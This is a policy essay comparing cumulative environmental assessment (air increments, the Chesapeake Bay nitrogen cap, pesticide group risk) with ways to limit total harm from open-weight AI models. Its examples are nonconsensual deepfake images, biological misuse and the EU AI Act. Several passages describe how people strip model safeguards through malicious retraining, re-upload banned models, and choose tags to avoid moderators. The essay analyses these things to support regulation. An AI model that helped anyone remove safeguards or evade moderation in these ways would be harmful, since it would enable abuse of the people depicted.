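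Other assessments have earned praise for their methods. The developers of Hornsea One, an offshore wind farm in the North Sea, explained how they compiled their list of other projects, what area and period they covered, and why they excluded some projects. The assessment for Tilbury2, a port expansion on the Thames, used qualitative judgement where there was too little information for calculations. Outside experts reviewed it, and the examining officials considered the approach reasonable and proportionate. These cases show that developers can do a clear and honest assessment, but not that birds or rivers benefited.

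Australia has tried to make developers' assessments more reliable. Companies planning large coal mines or coal seam gas projects that are likely to affect water significantly must consider those projects together with other developments. An independent scientific committee reviews the assessments and can catch careless or self-serving estimates, but the minister makes the final decision. Assessments of coal seam gas remain weak on how long the effects will last and on climate change.

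### Faults of method, authority and incentive

Researchers disagree about how much of the problem is scientific. Jones (2016), in *Cumulative effects assessment*, argues that numerical methods are largely available and that the biggest problems are elsewhere, such as in laws and institutions that don't suit the task. Several studies in Blakley and Russell's review put more weight on gaps in knowledge. In Germany, for example, consultants used the main terms interchangeably and were unsure which methods to apply. Jones also accepts that there are no objective rules for choosing an assessment's scope, scale or thresholds, so part of the task is political, as it was when Michigan set its limits on water withdrawals.

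One way to tell these faults apart is to ask whether a correct estimate would have changed the decision. In Yukon it might have, because assessors approved mines in the mistaken belief that no caribou lived there. In British Columbia it probably wouldn't have. The province and several First Nations had jointly produced what officials called the best available data on disturbance, but as Olszynski points out, the province didn't use it to manage total disturbance. A more accurate tool would have given an earlier warning, but the commission would still have had no clear power to stop further development.

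Legal authority isn't enough by itself either. New Zealand's main environmental law covers cumulative effects in both regional plans and individual projects, so officials could control them at both levels. But regional plans usually just mention cumulative effects and imply that officials will deal with them when deciding on individual projects, and the government has published little guidance on how to do that.

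The people who produce the estimates often benefit from low ones. A developer pays for an assessment to get approval, so it has reason to do only what approval requires. Blueberry complained that the Oil and Gas Commission relied on companies to apply its tool, although they had strong incentives to understate their impacts and the commission had limited ability to check their work. The province also had reason not to look too closely, because it was encouraging drilling through special royalty programmes, including one for wells that would otherwise be barely profitable. The Supreme Court of British Columbia found that delay had benefited the province, which kept approving permits while it worked on its framework.

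## Does a limit on the total work better than judging each project?

British Columbia had good data on the total disturbance in Blueberry's territory but no rule limiting it. Three American laws start with such a limit. One limits how much dirtier clean air may become, another limits how much pollution may enter a damaged river or bay, and the third limits the combined risk from pesticides that harm people in the same way. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) oversees all three.

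### A fixed allowance of extra air pollution

The Clean Air Act sets national limits on common pollutants. In the early 1970s, a region with very clean air could still get much dirtier before it reached them. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, persuaded the courts that EPA had to prevent this, and in 1977 Congress wrote a programme for clean areas into the Act. Stensvaag (2005), in *Preventing Significant Deterioration Under the Clean Air Act*, reduces it to a sum:

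ceiling = baseline + increment

The baseline is the concentration of a pollutant when the first large new source in the area applies for a permit. The increment is a fixed allowance that Congress or EPA sets in advance. In 2005 the yearly average allowance for small airborne particles was 17 micrograms per cubic metre in most clean areas. An area that started at 20 therefore had a ceiling of 37, below the national limit of 50. The national limit still applied everywhere, so an area that started at 40 could add only 10. In many national parks and wilderness areas the allowance was only 4, so a park that started at 20 had a ceiling of 24.

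Companies generally draw on the allowance in the order they apply. According to EPA (2018), an applicant must assess existing air quality and predict the effect of its project and the growth it brings. If the total would exceed the ceiling, the applicant should not get a permit. Whoever applies first has an advantage, and Stensvaag gives the example of two companies that want to process shale into oil. The first to get a permit might even welcome an error that set the ceiling too low, because a low ceiling could leave no room for the other.

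The baseline matters as much as the allowance. Recording it 10 units too high raises the room for growth from 17 to 27. The baseline date matters too, because small sources that start up before the first large application become part of the baseline, and later ones use up the allowance. EPA tried to avoid this difference by setting one date for the whole country, 7 August 1977. A court overruled it in 1979 because Congress had deliberately tied the date to the first application, expecting the applicant to supply a year of air measurements.

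In practice, those measurements often don't exist. In the second part of the study, Stensvaag (2006) found that regulators rarely write down a baseline or a ceiling, and don't rely on air monitoring to check compliance. Instead, they list the emissions added since the baseline date and use a computer model to estimate how much of the allowance has been used. EPA has argued that a year of monitoring burdens applicants and often serves no practical purpose. Stensvaag concludes that the agencies run the programme to maximize industrial growth.

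EPA's procedure can also excuse an applicant when the model predicts a violation, if the applicant's own contribution isn't significant. The procedure therefore returns to judging each project by its marginal contribution just when the total is too high. Stensvaag worked mainly from laws, rules and published decisions, not from the hundreds of permit files, so the study is better evidence of how the programme accounts for pollution than of how much the air has deteriorated.

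### Dividing the pollution in a bay

The Clean Water Act of 1972 deals with water that is already too dirty. States must identify waters that fail their standards, for instance because fish can't live in them, and calculate how much of each pollutant those waters can take. The result is a total maximum daily load, or TMDL:

TMDL = shares for point sources + shares for diffuse sources + margin of safety

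Point sources of water pollution, such as factories and sewage plants, discharge through a pipe or other fixed outlet and need a permit. Most diffuse sources, such as rain running off fields and roads, need no federal permit. *Clean Water Act* (2013), an audit by the US Government Accountability Office, describes a California limit on nitrogen. The limit allowed point sources a total of 5.5 pounds a day and required diffuse sources to cut their discharge by 90%, from about 84 pounds a day to 8.5. Officials could write the point-source limit into permits, but they mostly had to persuade landowners to make the diffuse cuts.

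The largest TMDL covers Chesapeake Bay, where nitrogen and phosphorus feed algae that use up the oxygen fish need. EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL Executive Summary* (2010) caps nitrogen from the surrounding land at 185.9 million pounds a year. Pennsylvania may release 73.9 million pounds of this, Virginia 53.4 million and Maryland 39.1 million. New York, West Virginia, Delaware and the District of Columbia share the other 19.5 million. Each jurisdiction then divided its allowance among sources such as farms, towns and sewage plants.

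*Development of the Chesapeake Bay Watershed Total Maximum Daily Load Allocation* (Linker, Batiuk and colleagues, 2013) explains how planners arrived at these shares. For each river basin, they modelled the pollution with no controls and with every practical control. The difference is the most that the basin could cut. Basins whose pollution does more damage to the bay had to make a larger part of their possible cut. Nitrogen from the north tends to do more damage because it stays in the bay longer, whereas much of the nitrogen from the southern rivers soon washes out to sea.

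In an invented example with two basins, a pound from the northern basin does twice as much damage as a pound from the southern one.

| | Northern basin | Southern basin |
|---|---|---|
| Load with no controls (million pounds a year) | 100 | 100 |
| Load with every practical control | 40 | 40 |
| Largest possible cut | 60 | 60 |
| Part of that cut required | 90% | 60% |
| Actual cut | 54 | 36 |
| Allowance | 46 | 64 |

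The allowances add up to 110 million pounds. If a pound from the south counts as one unit of damage and a pound from the other basin counts as two, the total damage is 2 × 46 + 64 = 156 million units. If both basins had made 75% of their possible cut, each would have an allowance of 55 million pounds. The total would still be 110 million pounds, but the damage would be 2 × 55 + 55 = 165 million units. A limit on pounds alone would treat these two outcomes as equal.

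Now suppose a new factory wants to discharge one million pounds a year in the northern basin, and all the allowances are in use. Under EPA's *Chesapeake Bay TMDL* (2010), a new point source without an allocation has to offset its entire discharge. The factory could pay for a cut of one million pounds nearby, or two million in the south, if the water near the factory would still meet local standards. The cuts must also go beyond those that other sources already had to make. Growth can therefore continue under a full cap, but new sources pay to offset every pound while older ones keep their allowances. A state can soften this by reserving part of its share for future growth.

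Which sources planners count can matter more than the headline figure. In 1987 the bay's governments promised to cut nutrients by at least 40%. When they divided up the work in 1992, they applied the 40% only to "controllable" pollution, which excluded pollution from the air, forests and three states that had not signed the agreement. According to Linker and colleagues, this reduced the promised cut in nitrogen to 22%.

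### Results for water

The 2010 plan set a deadline of 2025 for having all the necessary controls in place. The Chesapeake Bay Program's *Chesapeake Bay watershed jurisdictions continue working toward nitrogen and phosphorus goals* estimates that by then the region had met its sediment goal and made 90% of the planned cut in phosphorus, but only 57% of the planned cut in nitrogen. These figures are model estimates based on the controls people have installed, and the nitrogen goal is now 219.5 million pounds, so they aren't directly comparable with the 2010 cap. The governments now have until 2040 to meet revised targets.

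Sewage plants account for 64% of the nitrogen reduction since 2009. Farms and stormwater provided the largest cuts between 2020 and 2025, which suggests that voluntary programmes can work when they are funded. Virginia recently announced $304 million to share the cost of such measures with farmers. Maryland reports meeting 99% of its nitrogen goal, but the bay can still miss its target even when one state nearly meets its own.

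When a state falls behind, EPA can tighten permits, block new discharges or redirect grants. Most of these measures affect sources that need permits, regardless of who caused the shortfall. If farms miss their target, a city's sewage plant may have to make further cuts because EPA has power over the plant.

GAO found the same imbalance across the country. It surveyed the state officials responsible for a representative sample of 191 TMDLs more than five years old. Where the officials knew the outcome, 83% of the TMDLs had met their targets for point sources but only 20% had met those for diffuse sources. The officials didn't know the outcome for 36% of the point-source targets and 48% of the diffuse-source ones. Few of the waters had fully recovered.

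The difference between 83% and 20% suggests that limits work much better when regulators can enforce them, but the 83% probably overstates what the limits achieved. GAO cites an EPA study of 399 shares for point sources, in which 68% were already consistent with existing permits, so those sources could meet their targets without changing anything. GAO also didn't compare these waters with similar ones that had no TMDL, so its survey can't show how much cleaner the limits made them.

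States had completed only 122 of these limits (TMDLs) by 1996, more than two decades after the Act. The number rose to nearly 50,000 by 2012, largely because citizen groups had sued. In 2000 EPA issued a rule that would have required evidence that diffuse pollution would fall, but Congress barred the agency from spending money on it, and EPA withdrew the rule two years later. GAO asked Congress to reconsider the voluntary approach but closed the request in 2017 because Congress had not acted. In December 2023 EPA still had no plans for the stronger rules GAO wanted.

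### Pesticides that act alike

The Food Quality Protection Act of 1996 applies a limit to a group of products. When EPA decides how much of a pesticide may remain on food, it must consider the combined effects of substances that share a "common mechanism of toxicity". According to an OECD document, such pesticides cause the same toxic effect in the same organ through essentially the same biochemical steps. In 1999, EPA identified the first such group, the organophosphates, which disable an enzyme that the nervous system needs. A child who eats traces of several organophosphates receives something like one larger dose of a single poison. Similarly, several products built on one AI model can expose a customer to the same flaw.

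The tolerable level comes from the Act's safety standard, a "reasonable certainty of no harm", which EPA's *Assessing Cumulative Risk* applies to the group as a whole. EPA's *Organophosphate Cumulative Risk Assessment; Notice of Availability* (2006) covers exposure to the organophosphates, a group of more than 30 chemicals, through food, drinking water, the home and other sources outside work, so it leaves out farm workers' exposure on the job. Because some chemicals are stronger than others, assessors convert the doses to a common scale before adding them. If pesticide A is twice as strong as pesticide B, three units of A and four of B count as ten units of B.

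EPA does not divide the acceptable risk among manufacturers. It sets a separate residue limit for each pesticide on each food, and if the combined risk is too high, it has to choose which uses to restrict. According to EPA's *Reregistration Eligibility Decision for Carbofuran* (2007), the agency also treated its decisions on individual members of a second group, the N-methyl carbamates, as interim until it had assessed the whole group, so a pesticide could pass its own review without getting a final decision.

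EPA finished assessing the ten carbamates in September 2007, six years after identifying them as a group and a year after the Act's deadline for reviewing existing food limits. EPA's *N-methyl Carbamate Revised Cumulative Risk Assessment Available for Public Comment* (2007) concluded that their combined risk would be below the level of concern once certain restrictions were in place. The most drastic decision, confirmed in *Risk Management Decisions for Individual N-methyl Carbamate Pesticides* (2007), was that every US use of the insecticide carbofuran was ineligible for renewed approval.

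But carbofuran would have failed even without the group assessment. EPA had rejected its domestic uses in 2006 because of its own risks to health and wildlife. EPA's *Carbofuran; Final Tolerance Revocations* (2009) then withdrew all the limits for residues on food, on the ground that total exposure to carbofuran alone was unsafe. After a court ruling in 2010, EPA had to restore four limits for imported food. The case shows that a regulator can remove one product from a group to lower the total for everyone exposed.

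The evidence from organophosphates is also ambiguous. In its *Revised Cumulative Risk Assessment for Organophosphate Pesticides Released for Review* (2002), EPA expected virtually all of more than a thousand limits on pesticide residue in food to meet the standard. That could mean that earlier restrictions had already reduced the risk, or that the test was too lenient. Earthjustice, an environmental law group, argues in a petition that EPA's later review of these pesticides stalled, and that EPA still allows uses on food that it found unsafe in its own assessments.

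### What a limit needs

A limit on the total can prevent a build-up that separate project reviews would allow, but only if regulators can measure the right quantity. Experts who reviewed 25 TMDLs for GAO found that 17 did not show that fixing the identified problem would restore the water. One Alabama plan aimed to correct low oxygen in a creek, although samples had never violated the oxygen standard. The experts thought the plan might have overlooked other causes, such as low water flow, in which case meeting its target would do little for the fish.

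Someone also has to decide what level is tolerable, as Michigan's legislature did for its rivers, but that level doesn't have to match a natural threshold. No particular harm to people's lungs begins when an area uses up its seventeenth microgram of extra particles. Lawmakers wanted clean areas to stay fairly clean, and they accepted a somewhat arbitrary number to do it.

The limit then has to apply to sources that officials can identify. Mariposa Lake in Iowa receives runoff from only 580 acres of farmland, but its TMDL sets one phosphorus limit for all of that land without locating the worst sources. Even when farmers act to reduce runoff, EPA may not find out, because the Department of Agriculture pays for many of these projects and a 2008 law bars it from revealing where they are unless the farmers agree.

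Finally, a regulator must be able to refuse new entrants once the allowance is used up. The air programme formally has that power but weakens it by excusing small contributions. EPA can refuse a pesticide or a new discharge pipe, but it can't order a farmer to plant grass along a stream. If the total is already too high, the regulator must also be able to make existing sources cut back. Chesapeake Bay could recover only if existing polluters did so, and carbofuran's makers lost uses that EPA had previously allowed. A regulator that can't force such cuts has to set the limit before existing sources reach it.

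## Which environmental methods carry over to open models?

The total harm from open-weight models is hard to limit because nobody can impose cuts on existing copies. Some parts of the environmental method, such as choosing what to protect and listing what affects it, don't depend on that power because they mainly require information. Dividing up an allowance for harm, however, requires authority over every source.

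*Human rights, democracy, and the rule of law assurance framework* (2022), a proposal for assessing how AI systems affect people's rights, already asks assessors to consider a system alongside others like it. One customer-service chatbot may displace few workers, but similar chatbots across a whole industry could displace many. Other researchers have proposed individual steps that resemble environmental methods. The last column of this table goes further than these proposals. Its entries are inferred from environmental practice and have not been tested for AI.

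| Element | Fit | Published proposals for AI | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valued component | Good | Li and colleagues would specify the harmful outcome | Start from the people harmed, whatever tool caused it |
| Boundaries | Fair | *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* includes foreseeable misuse | Include every tool an offender could switch to |
| Inventory of activities | Fair | Casper and colleagues discuss inferring models' origins | Add services and closed models, and weight by use |
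| Baseline | Good | Alaga and Chen would have developers state theirs | Always report the change since a fixed date too |
| Threshold | Fair | Tse and colleagues would review release thresholds as capabilities accumulate | Let a measured rise in harm trigger action |
| Allocation | Poor | – | Divide up duties, not permitted harm |
| Monitoring | Fair | Tse and colleagues suggest indirect signals of misuse | Survey victims regularly |

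### Choosing what to protect and what to count

An environmental assessor can start from what may be harmed, such as the trout in a stream. For open models, the equivalent is a group of people and a harm, such as older bank customers who lose savings to fraud. This method carries over well because a count of defrauded customers includes fraud committed with open models, closed models or no AI at all, and no one has to identify the model first. Li and colleagues warn that an average can hide a subgroup that is faring badly. For instance, if a harm doubled among teenage girls, a national average might barely change.

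Geographic boundaries are harder to carry over. A watershed works as a boundary because water runs downhill, but a model file can reach any country in minutes. An assessor could instead define the scope as every tool that people could use for the same harmful purpose. A government can still measure harm to its own residents, even if the offenders are abroad. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems, so an assessor would often have to begin by making that list.

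The choice of boundary can change the result as much as it does for a housing development. *Deepfakes on Demand* examined variants of two popular image models, Stable Diffusion and Flux. In its sample, 0.3% of the Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face were for making pictures of identifiable people, compared with 35% of the Flux variants on Civitai, a site where people share image and video models. An assessor who looked only at the Stable Diffusion variants on Hugging Face could conclude that there was hardly a problem.

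An inventory of activities would help most with small sources. Nelson and Shirley explain that an ordinary environmental assessment may treat other activities as background, while a cumulative assessment identifies who is responsible for them. This can reveal sources that no rule covers and suggest more ways to reduce the total harm. For open models, the inventory would include hosting sites, the makers of popular derivatives, and paid services built on them.

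Environmental inventories rely heavily on permits, and nobody needs a permit to upload a model. Researchers can infer many models' origins from their weights, but Casper and colleagues consider evaluating thousands of models for safety an unsolved problem. Testing what each model could do after malicious retraining would be especially expensive. A realistic inventory would test a sample from each family and only count the rest.

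### Baselines, limits and monitoring

A fixed baseline is easy to adopt as a reporting rule. Every assessment of a new model could state the change since a set date, such as the end of 2021, as well as the change since last month. Estimating conditions at the earlier date is difficult, but environmental assessors face the same difficulty with rivers that nobody measured before the first dam was built.

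Thresholds carry over less well, because society has no equivalent of a river's flow that could be used to calculate how much harm it can absorb. The closest attempt is a framework by Tse and colleagues, in which a threshold is crossed when a model's capabilities, the people who might misuse it and the conditions of its use together exceed society's ability to withstand the harm. The same model could therefore be acceptable in a country with good defences and unacceptable in one without. Michigan's water limits work similarly, since a withdrawal that is harmless in one river may be too much for another. But Michigan has a numerical limit for each river, while the AI framework relies on overall judgement.

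Even a precise limit could not work the way an environmental limit does, because nobody can recall an open model that is later found to exceed it. This suggests that a limit on measured harm would be most useful as a trigger for defensive measures, so that nobody can keep postponing them.

Allocation carries over worst. The Chesapeake Bay states could divide up a nitrogen limit because farms and sewage plants produce food and clean water, and some pollution is tolerable in exchange. Few people would accept a rule that allowed each developer's models to be used to defraud a set number of people a year. Developers also couldn't keep to such a limit, because they have no control over downloaded copies. Regulators could still divide up duties, for example by making developers responsible for training data and hosting sites responsible for removals.

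Monitoring of open models has to be indirect. Tse and colleagues suggest watching publicly hosted derivatives, sharing warnings about incidents, and using abuse of comparable closed models as a clue to what people do with open ones. They accept that these methods miss a lot. Surveys of victims could partly fill this gap, but they would work badly for harms that victims don't notice, such as a slow change in their beliefs or a fraud they never discover.

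### Model families and pesticide groups

The closest environmental parallel to a family of derivative models is a group of pesticides that poison people in the same way. EPA's *Guidance on Cumulative Risk Assessment of Pesticide Chemicals* (2002) starts by identifying the group. Assessors may then run a simple screen with deliberately pessimistic assumptions, for example that farmers treat every crop with every chemical registered for it. If the total still looks safe, they can stop. Otherwise, they select the chemicals that matter most, explain why they left out the others, and choose one well-studied member as the index chemical, whose potency sets the common scale for adding up exposures.

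By inference, an assessor could treat the base model as the index and multiply each model's number of conversations by the ratio of its failure rate to the base model's. In this invented example, three models sometimes give dangerous medical advice.

| Model | Conversations | Failure rate relative to base | Equivalent conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 1,000,000 | 1 | 1,000,000 |
| Compressed copy | 400,000 | 1 | 400,000 |
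| Medical finetune | 200,000 | 3 | 600,000 |
| Total | 1,600,000 | | 2,000,000 |

If the base model fails once in 100,000 conversations, we would expect 20 failures across the family. Someone who assessed only the base model would expect 10. The finetune causes 6 of the 20 with only an eighth of the conversations, so it is the best place to start.

The method works for accidents, but it would overstate the harm from deliberate misuse, because people can often substitute one near-identical model for another. A model's relative failure rate is also harder to measure than a chemical's strength, since each deployment has its own instructions and tools.

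Models with a shared origin may not share a flaw. EPA's *Cumulative Assessment of Risk from Pesticides* lists five groups of pesticides whose members the agency has assessed together. The agency also examined thiocarbamates and dithiocarbamates and found that, despite their similar names, they did not share a common mechanism. An AI assessor should likewise treat a shared base model as a reason to test for a common flaw. Testing could also add unrelated models to the group, since some models from different companies make almost identical mistakes.

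The definition of a family matters too. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) define one as a named and versioned set of models from a single developer, including all its releases and derivatives. This is practical for counting, but it can group quite different models together. Their data on Stable Diffusion show large differences between versions, so they analysed the versions separately.

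### A trial assessment: intimate images made without consent

Sexual images of real people made without their consent are a good test case, because researchers have counted many of the tools that make them and the harm is already happening. The data below come from published studies, but the assessment, including its trigger, is an inference from environmental practice.

The valued component is the people these images depict, most of them women and girls. An assessor should report separately on public figures, private adults and children. Some variants in *Deepfakes on Demand* targeted people who were not famous, including one person with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers. Images of children need their own assessment because the law treats them differently and specialist organisations already collect reports of them.

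An assessment could count victims in only one country, but its boundary for tools has to be wider and include closed models as well as open ones, because an offender can use either.

| Tools | What researchers counted | What the count leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Variants tagged "Celebrity" on Civitai | 34,439, with 14.9 million downloads | Pictures made, and variants that people share privately |
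| Open video models | 10 families, each including a model with over 10,000 downloads a month | How many users are offenders |
| Websites that make fake intimate images | 34 providers, with 24 million visitors in September 2023 | Which models they ran |
| Closed models | Up to 7,751 sexualized images an hour from xAI's Grok in January 2026 | Other closed models, and Grok's total |

The first row comes from *Deepfakes on Demand*. The other rows come from Kamachee and colleagues, who took the website and Grok figures from other investigators. The numbers can't be added together because one variant may produce no pictures or thousands.

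A suitable fixed baseline is the period before August 2022, when Stability AI released the first version of Stable Diffusion with open weights. The baseline is above zero because photo-editing software could already produce such images, and Kamachee and colleagues note that programs for creating fake nudes had been spreading since 2017. An assessor would have to estimate how many people were victims each year before the release, perhaps by asking survey respondents when someone first made such an image of them.

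*Deepfakes on Demand* cites a survey in which 15% of American high school students had heard of a sexual deepfake of someone connected with their school, and another in which 13% of British teenagers had some experience of a sexual deepfake. Neither figure measures the number of victims, because a whole school may hear about one picture, and a teenager may have "experience" of a deepfake because a friend showed it to them.

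The available data show changes in the tools more clearly. The number of new "Celebrity" variants on Civitai jumped in August 2024, the month Black Forest Labs released Flux, and reached almost 2,400 in December. Within five months, the sample in *Deepfakes on Demand* included 1,271 Flux variants depicting identifiable people, compared with 810 for the much older Stable Diffusion. The timing suggests that Flux contributed to the increase, but the site was also growing and customization was getting easier for other reasons.

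### What a single-release test would miss

If an assessor had tested Flux against the latest Stable Diffusion before Flux's release, they might have reported a small increase in ability, because people could already use the older model to make fake pictures of a chosen person. A test of how easily users could customize Flux might have given some warning, but it would not have shown how many variants people had already made or how many women those variants depicted.

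Three versions of Stable Diffusion show the same problem over a longer period. Kamachee and colleagues compared how many variants of each version on Civitai had tags for sexual or other explicit content.

| Version | First released | Training data | Variants tagged explicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.x | August 2022 | Included sexual images | 37,075 |
| 2.x | November 2022 | Filtered to remove them | 186 |
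| XL | July 2023 | Not disclosed | 19,015 |

Anyone testing version 2 alone would have rightly praised the filtering. However, users who wanted explicit images complained and could keep using version 1, so the safer release did not remove the existing tools. Version XL could then have passed a comparison with version 1 while adding 19,015 variants to the total. The versions also differed in design and popularity, so differences in their outcomes can't be attributed to filtering alone. Explicit content also includes pictures of imaginary people and consenting adults, so these figures are only a rough guide to abuse.

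Looking at the total also shows when an intervention may have moved the problem elsewhere. Civitai banned models of real people in May 2025, under pressure from payment companies and new regulations. Users then archived more than 5,000 of the models and uploaded them to Hugging Face, where some stayed for nearly five months despite requests to remove them. Civitai's figures alone would have made the ban look like a complete success. Even so, the archive was much smaller than the almost 35,000 models researchers had counted earlier, so the ban probably made these models harder to find.

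The inventory shows places to intervene that are outside model developers' control. One Civitai user had uploaded 975 of the celebrity variants, while about half of the 2,804 uploaders had shared only one. Banning a few prolific accounts would remove many variants quickly but leave many occasional uploaders.

Kamachee and colleagues argue that safeguards on new models are worthwhile even though older models without them are already available, because obstacles can deter casual offenders, many of whom are teenagers with little technical skill. They cite research on piracy, which found that removing links from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14% even though determined users could still find illegal copies. The size of the effect may differ for open models, because someone who wants to humiliate a classmate has no legal substitute, as someone who wants a film does.

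The number of pictures and victims is not the only missing evidence. Kamachee and colleagues contacted the developers of all ten video families about their safeguards and received one brief reply. None of the ten had reported testing whether further training could make its model produce sexual content. The study also covered mainly English-language sites, and abuse may differ elsewhere.

A trigger could combine a slow measure with a fast one. Under a hypothetical rule, a government would survey the public every year and act if the share of people victimized in the past year had risen by a quarter since the first survey. It would also act if the number of new variants depicting real people doubled within three months across the main hosting sites. Either event would start measures agreed beforehand, such as searching the hosting sites for all variants in the fastest-growing family and contacting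 the payment companies used by the worst services. Developers of the next image models would have to test them after malicious retraining.

The threshold of a quarter would not mean the existing number of victims was acceptable, and removing images and prosecuting offenders should continue regardless. The threshold only determines when those efforts are clearly not enough. Reports should give it alongside the estimate for the period before August 2022, because a first survey taken now would otherwise make several years of added abuse look normal.

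### Biological misuse

The same method needs different measures for biological attacks. Past attacks are too rare to reveal a trend, and waiting for the number of victims to rise would mean failing to prevent the harm. A limit would have to apply to what available models enable people to do, or to people's access to dangerous materials.

When OpenAI released gpt-oss, several open models already had similar biological ability, so each could pass a comparison with the others. Zhang notes that on one test gpt-oss-120b was only 1.2 percentage points behind OpenAI's leading closed model. Adding up the models' scores would be meaningless, because an attacker needs only one good enough model.

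An assessor could instead ask what each kind of user could do with the most dangerous version of the most capable open model. Tse and colleagues distinguish ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced actors. An ordinary user doesn't have to remove a model's safeguards if a professional team has already published a version without them. For this reason, and because hosted models have additional safeguards, the framework would set lower capability thresholds for open models than for closed ones.

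By inference, a public body could retest the leading open models together every few months with the newest tools and retraining methods. This would catch dangers that a test before release cannot, because a model may become more useful to an attacker years later when someone connects it to better software. The trigger for a response could be a controlled study in which one of these models gave novices substantial help with a dangerous task. Since nobody could recall the model, the response would have to include stronger checks by companies that sell synthetic DNA, faster detection of outbreaks, and restraint in releasing more capable models.

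Developers can try to keep models below the limit by removing dangerous biology from the training data. Casper and colleagues consider this promising because some models trained this way resist attempts to teach them the missing knowledge. But OpenAI's filtering of gpt-oss was ineffective, and a model that lacks the knowledge may still be able to use a scientific paper a user gives it. A capability limit therefore has to apply to the model together with the tools and documents users can add.

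### Where the parallel breaks down

Cumulative assessment can only work for open models if it covers groups of them. A new factory takes years and a lot of money to build, so officials have time to assess it. Copying a model costs almost nothing, and people publish hundreds of derivatives a day, too many to assess individually.

Unlike pollution, which usually weakens with distance from its source, a copied model file works equally well everywhere, so one country's limit on releases would protect its residents only if other countries adopted similar limits. The country's own defences against the resulting harm, such as payment checks, would work wherever the model came from.

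A developer who needs an environmental permit has to supply information and wait for a decision, but people who upload models usually don't. Hosting sites are the nearest thing to a permit office, but Tse and colleagues note that restrictions on the use of an original model often disappear when someone uploads a derivative. This lack of control over uploads, together with the impossibility of recalling a release, weakens the comparison most because it removes a regulator's two main ways of controlling total harm, which are refusing new sources and making existing ones cut back.

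Unlike rivers, people who upload models may also try to evade measurement. *Deepfakes on Demand* found the tag "sexy" on 4,998 of the celebrity variants but "nsfw", a common label for explicit material, on only 46. Uploaders may have been avoiding words that would draw a moderator's attention. If a trigger depended on such tags, offenders could keep the count low by choosing different words. A published list of the most abused models could also guide newcomers to them. An assessor would need several measures, including some that offenders can't influence.

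A polluted river can recover once the pollution stops, whereas a capable open model remains available to anyone who wants it. Acting early is therefore more important for models than for pollution, even though the evidence is weakest at that stage.

Finally, benefits accumulate along with harms. A factory's benefits rarely make a river better able to absorb waste, but open models may help society withstand misuse, for example by helping security staff find and repair flaws. Tse and colleagues say the net effect depends on whether these defences improve faster than attackers' abilities. A cumulative assessment should therefore record what defenders, researchers and other users gain, as well as counting victims.

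### The burden on small developers

A student who publishes a compressed copy of a model can't find out what thousands of other people are doing with similar copies, so requiring the student to assess the total harm would be like asking the owner of one gas well to study the whole prairie. Kamachee and colleagues point out that even some ordinary safeguards, such as releasing a model in stages, are harder for academics and small developers than for large companies. A demanding assessment requirement would probably lead honest hobbyists to stop publishing while offenders ignored it.

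Regulators with far more money also find this work difficult. EPA (2016) acknowledged that a full cumulative assessment takes extensive resources and data, and is not necessary or even feasible for every existing class of pesticide.

EPA assesses groups of pesticides that many companies make, which suggests that a public body could assess whole families of models. The maker of an ordinary derivative would have to declare only its base model and any change to its safety behaviour. The base model's developer, which usually has more staff and better test data, would give the assessors its results. Someone who deliberately removed a model's safeguards, or trained it to depict a real person, would bear more responsibility because that harm is within their control.

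The public body could also save effort by starting with a rough screen. In EPA's *Pesticide Cumulative Risk Assessment*, assessors first review the toxicological information they already have, then carry out a risk-based screen only if necessary. For models, the first step could use existing test scores and download records to set aside families that are too weak or too little used to matter for the harm being assessed. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend lighter measures for releases well below the frontier. Their criterion would need an exception for image abuse, where a small, outdated model can still do serious damage.

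Public assessment also has weaknesses. A poor result could stigmatize thousands of harmless derivatives, and assessors with no power over hosting sites or services could end up like the officials in British Columbia, who kept issuing permits despite having good maps. EPA also took six years to assess the carbamates. Developers would release several new generations of models in half that time, so assessors would have to publish rough estimates early and correct them often.

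## Do present AI rules look at the total or at one model at a time?

The main AI rules in the European Union, the United States and China mostly apply to one model, developer or service at a time, much as an environmental permit applies to one project. The EU's rules come closest to considering the total, because they take some account of how widely people use a model and of what happens with similar ones. But they don't make anyone responsible for adding up the harm.

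### Which models the EU regulates most strictly

According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, the EU's AI Act has applied to general-purpose models, which can do many kinds of task, since 2 August 2025. Its strictest duties cover models with "systemic risk". This risk must come specifically from high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also affect the EU market significantly and be able to spread at scale to products built on the model.

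The part of the definition about spreading describes a shared flaw in a family of derivatives quite well. But the part about capabilities sets a standard that rises as the best models improve. A model that equalled the best in 2025 may be far behind by 2027, although it is just as dangerous as before. Many models slightly behind the leaders could therefore do great harm together without any of them meeting the definition.

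A fixed threshold makes up for some of this. *Article 51*, a page of the European Commission's online guide to the Act, gives the text as of 27 July 2026, after the Digital Omnibus amendments. The Act still presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic steps of computer arithmetic. This threshold doesn't rise when a better model appears, though the Commission must update it when necessary to reflect the state of the art.

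The experts who led the drafting of the EU's code of practice want the Commission to focus on frontier models, for instance by raising the threshold. They had assumed that the duties would fall on 5 to 15 providers, and cited estimates that hundreds of models would pass the threshold within a few years. A higher threshold would spare many developers a demanding process, and would also exempt most of the near-identical models just behind the leaders.

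The European Commission can designate a model as having systemic risk even if it falls below the threshold. Its *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) mentions the number of users, scalability and access to tools as possible grounds. The full list, in the European Union's *Criteria for the designation of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk*, begins with a model's size, training data and training compute. Under these criteria, a model is also presumed to have a high impact because of its reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it.

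The business-user criterion is the closest the Act comes to measuring exposure, but it applies to each model separately. Twenty near-identical models with 9,000 business users each would have 180,000 in total, yet none would reach the threshold. The criterion also works poorly for open models, because companies can download them without registering with anyone.

### What the code of practice compares

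Providers can follow a voluntary code to show that they meet the Act's duties. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the 2025 code for models with systemic risk, requires a full assessment before release. The assessment always covers four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; large cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Developers of open-weight models with systemic risk get no exemption.

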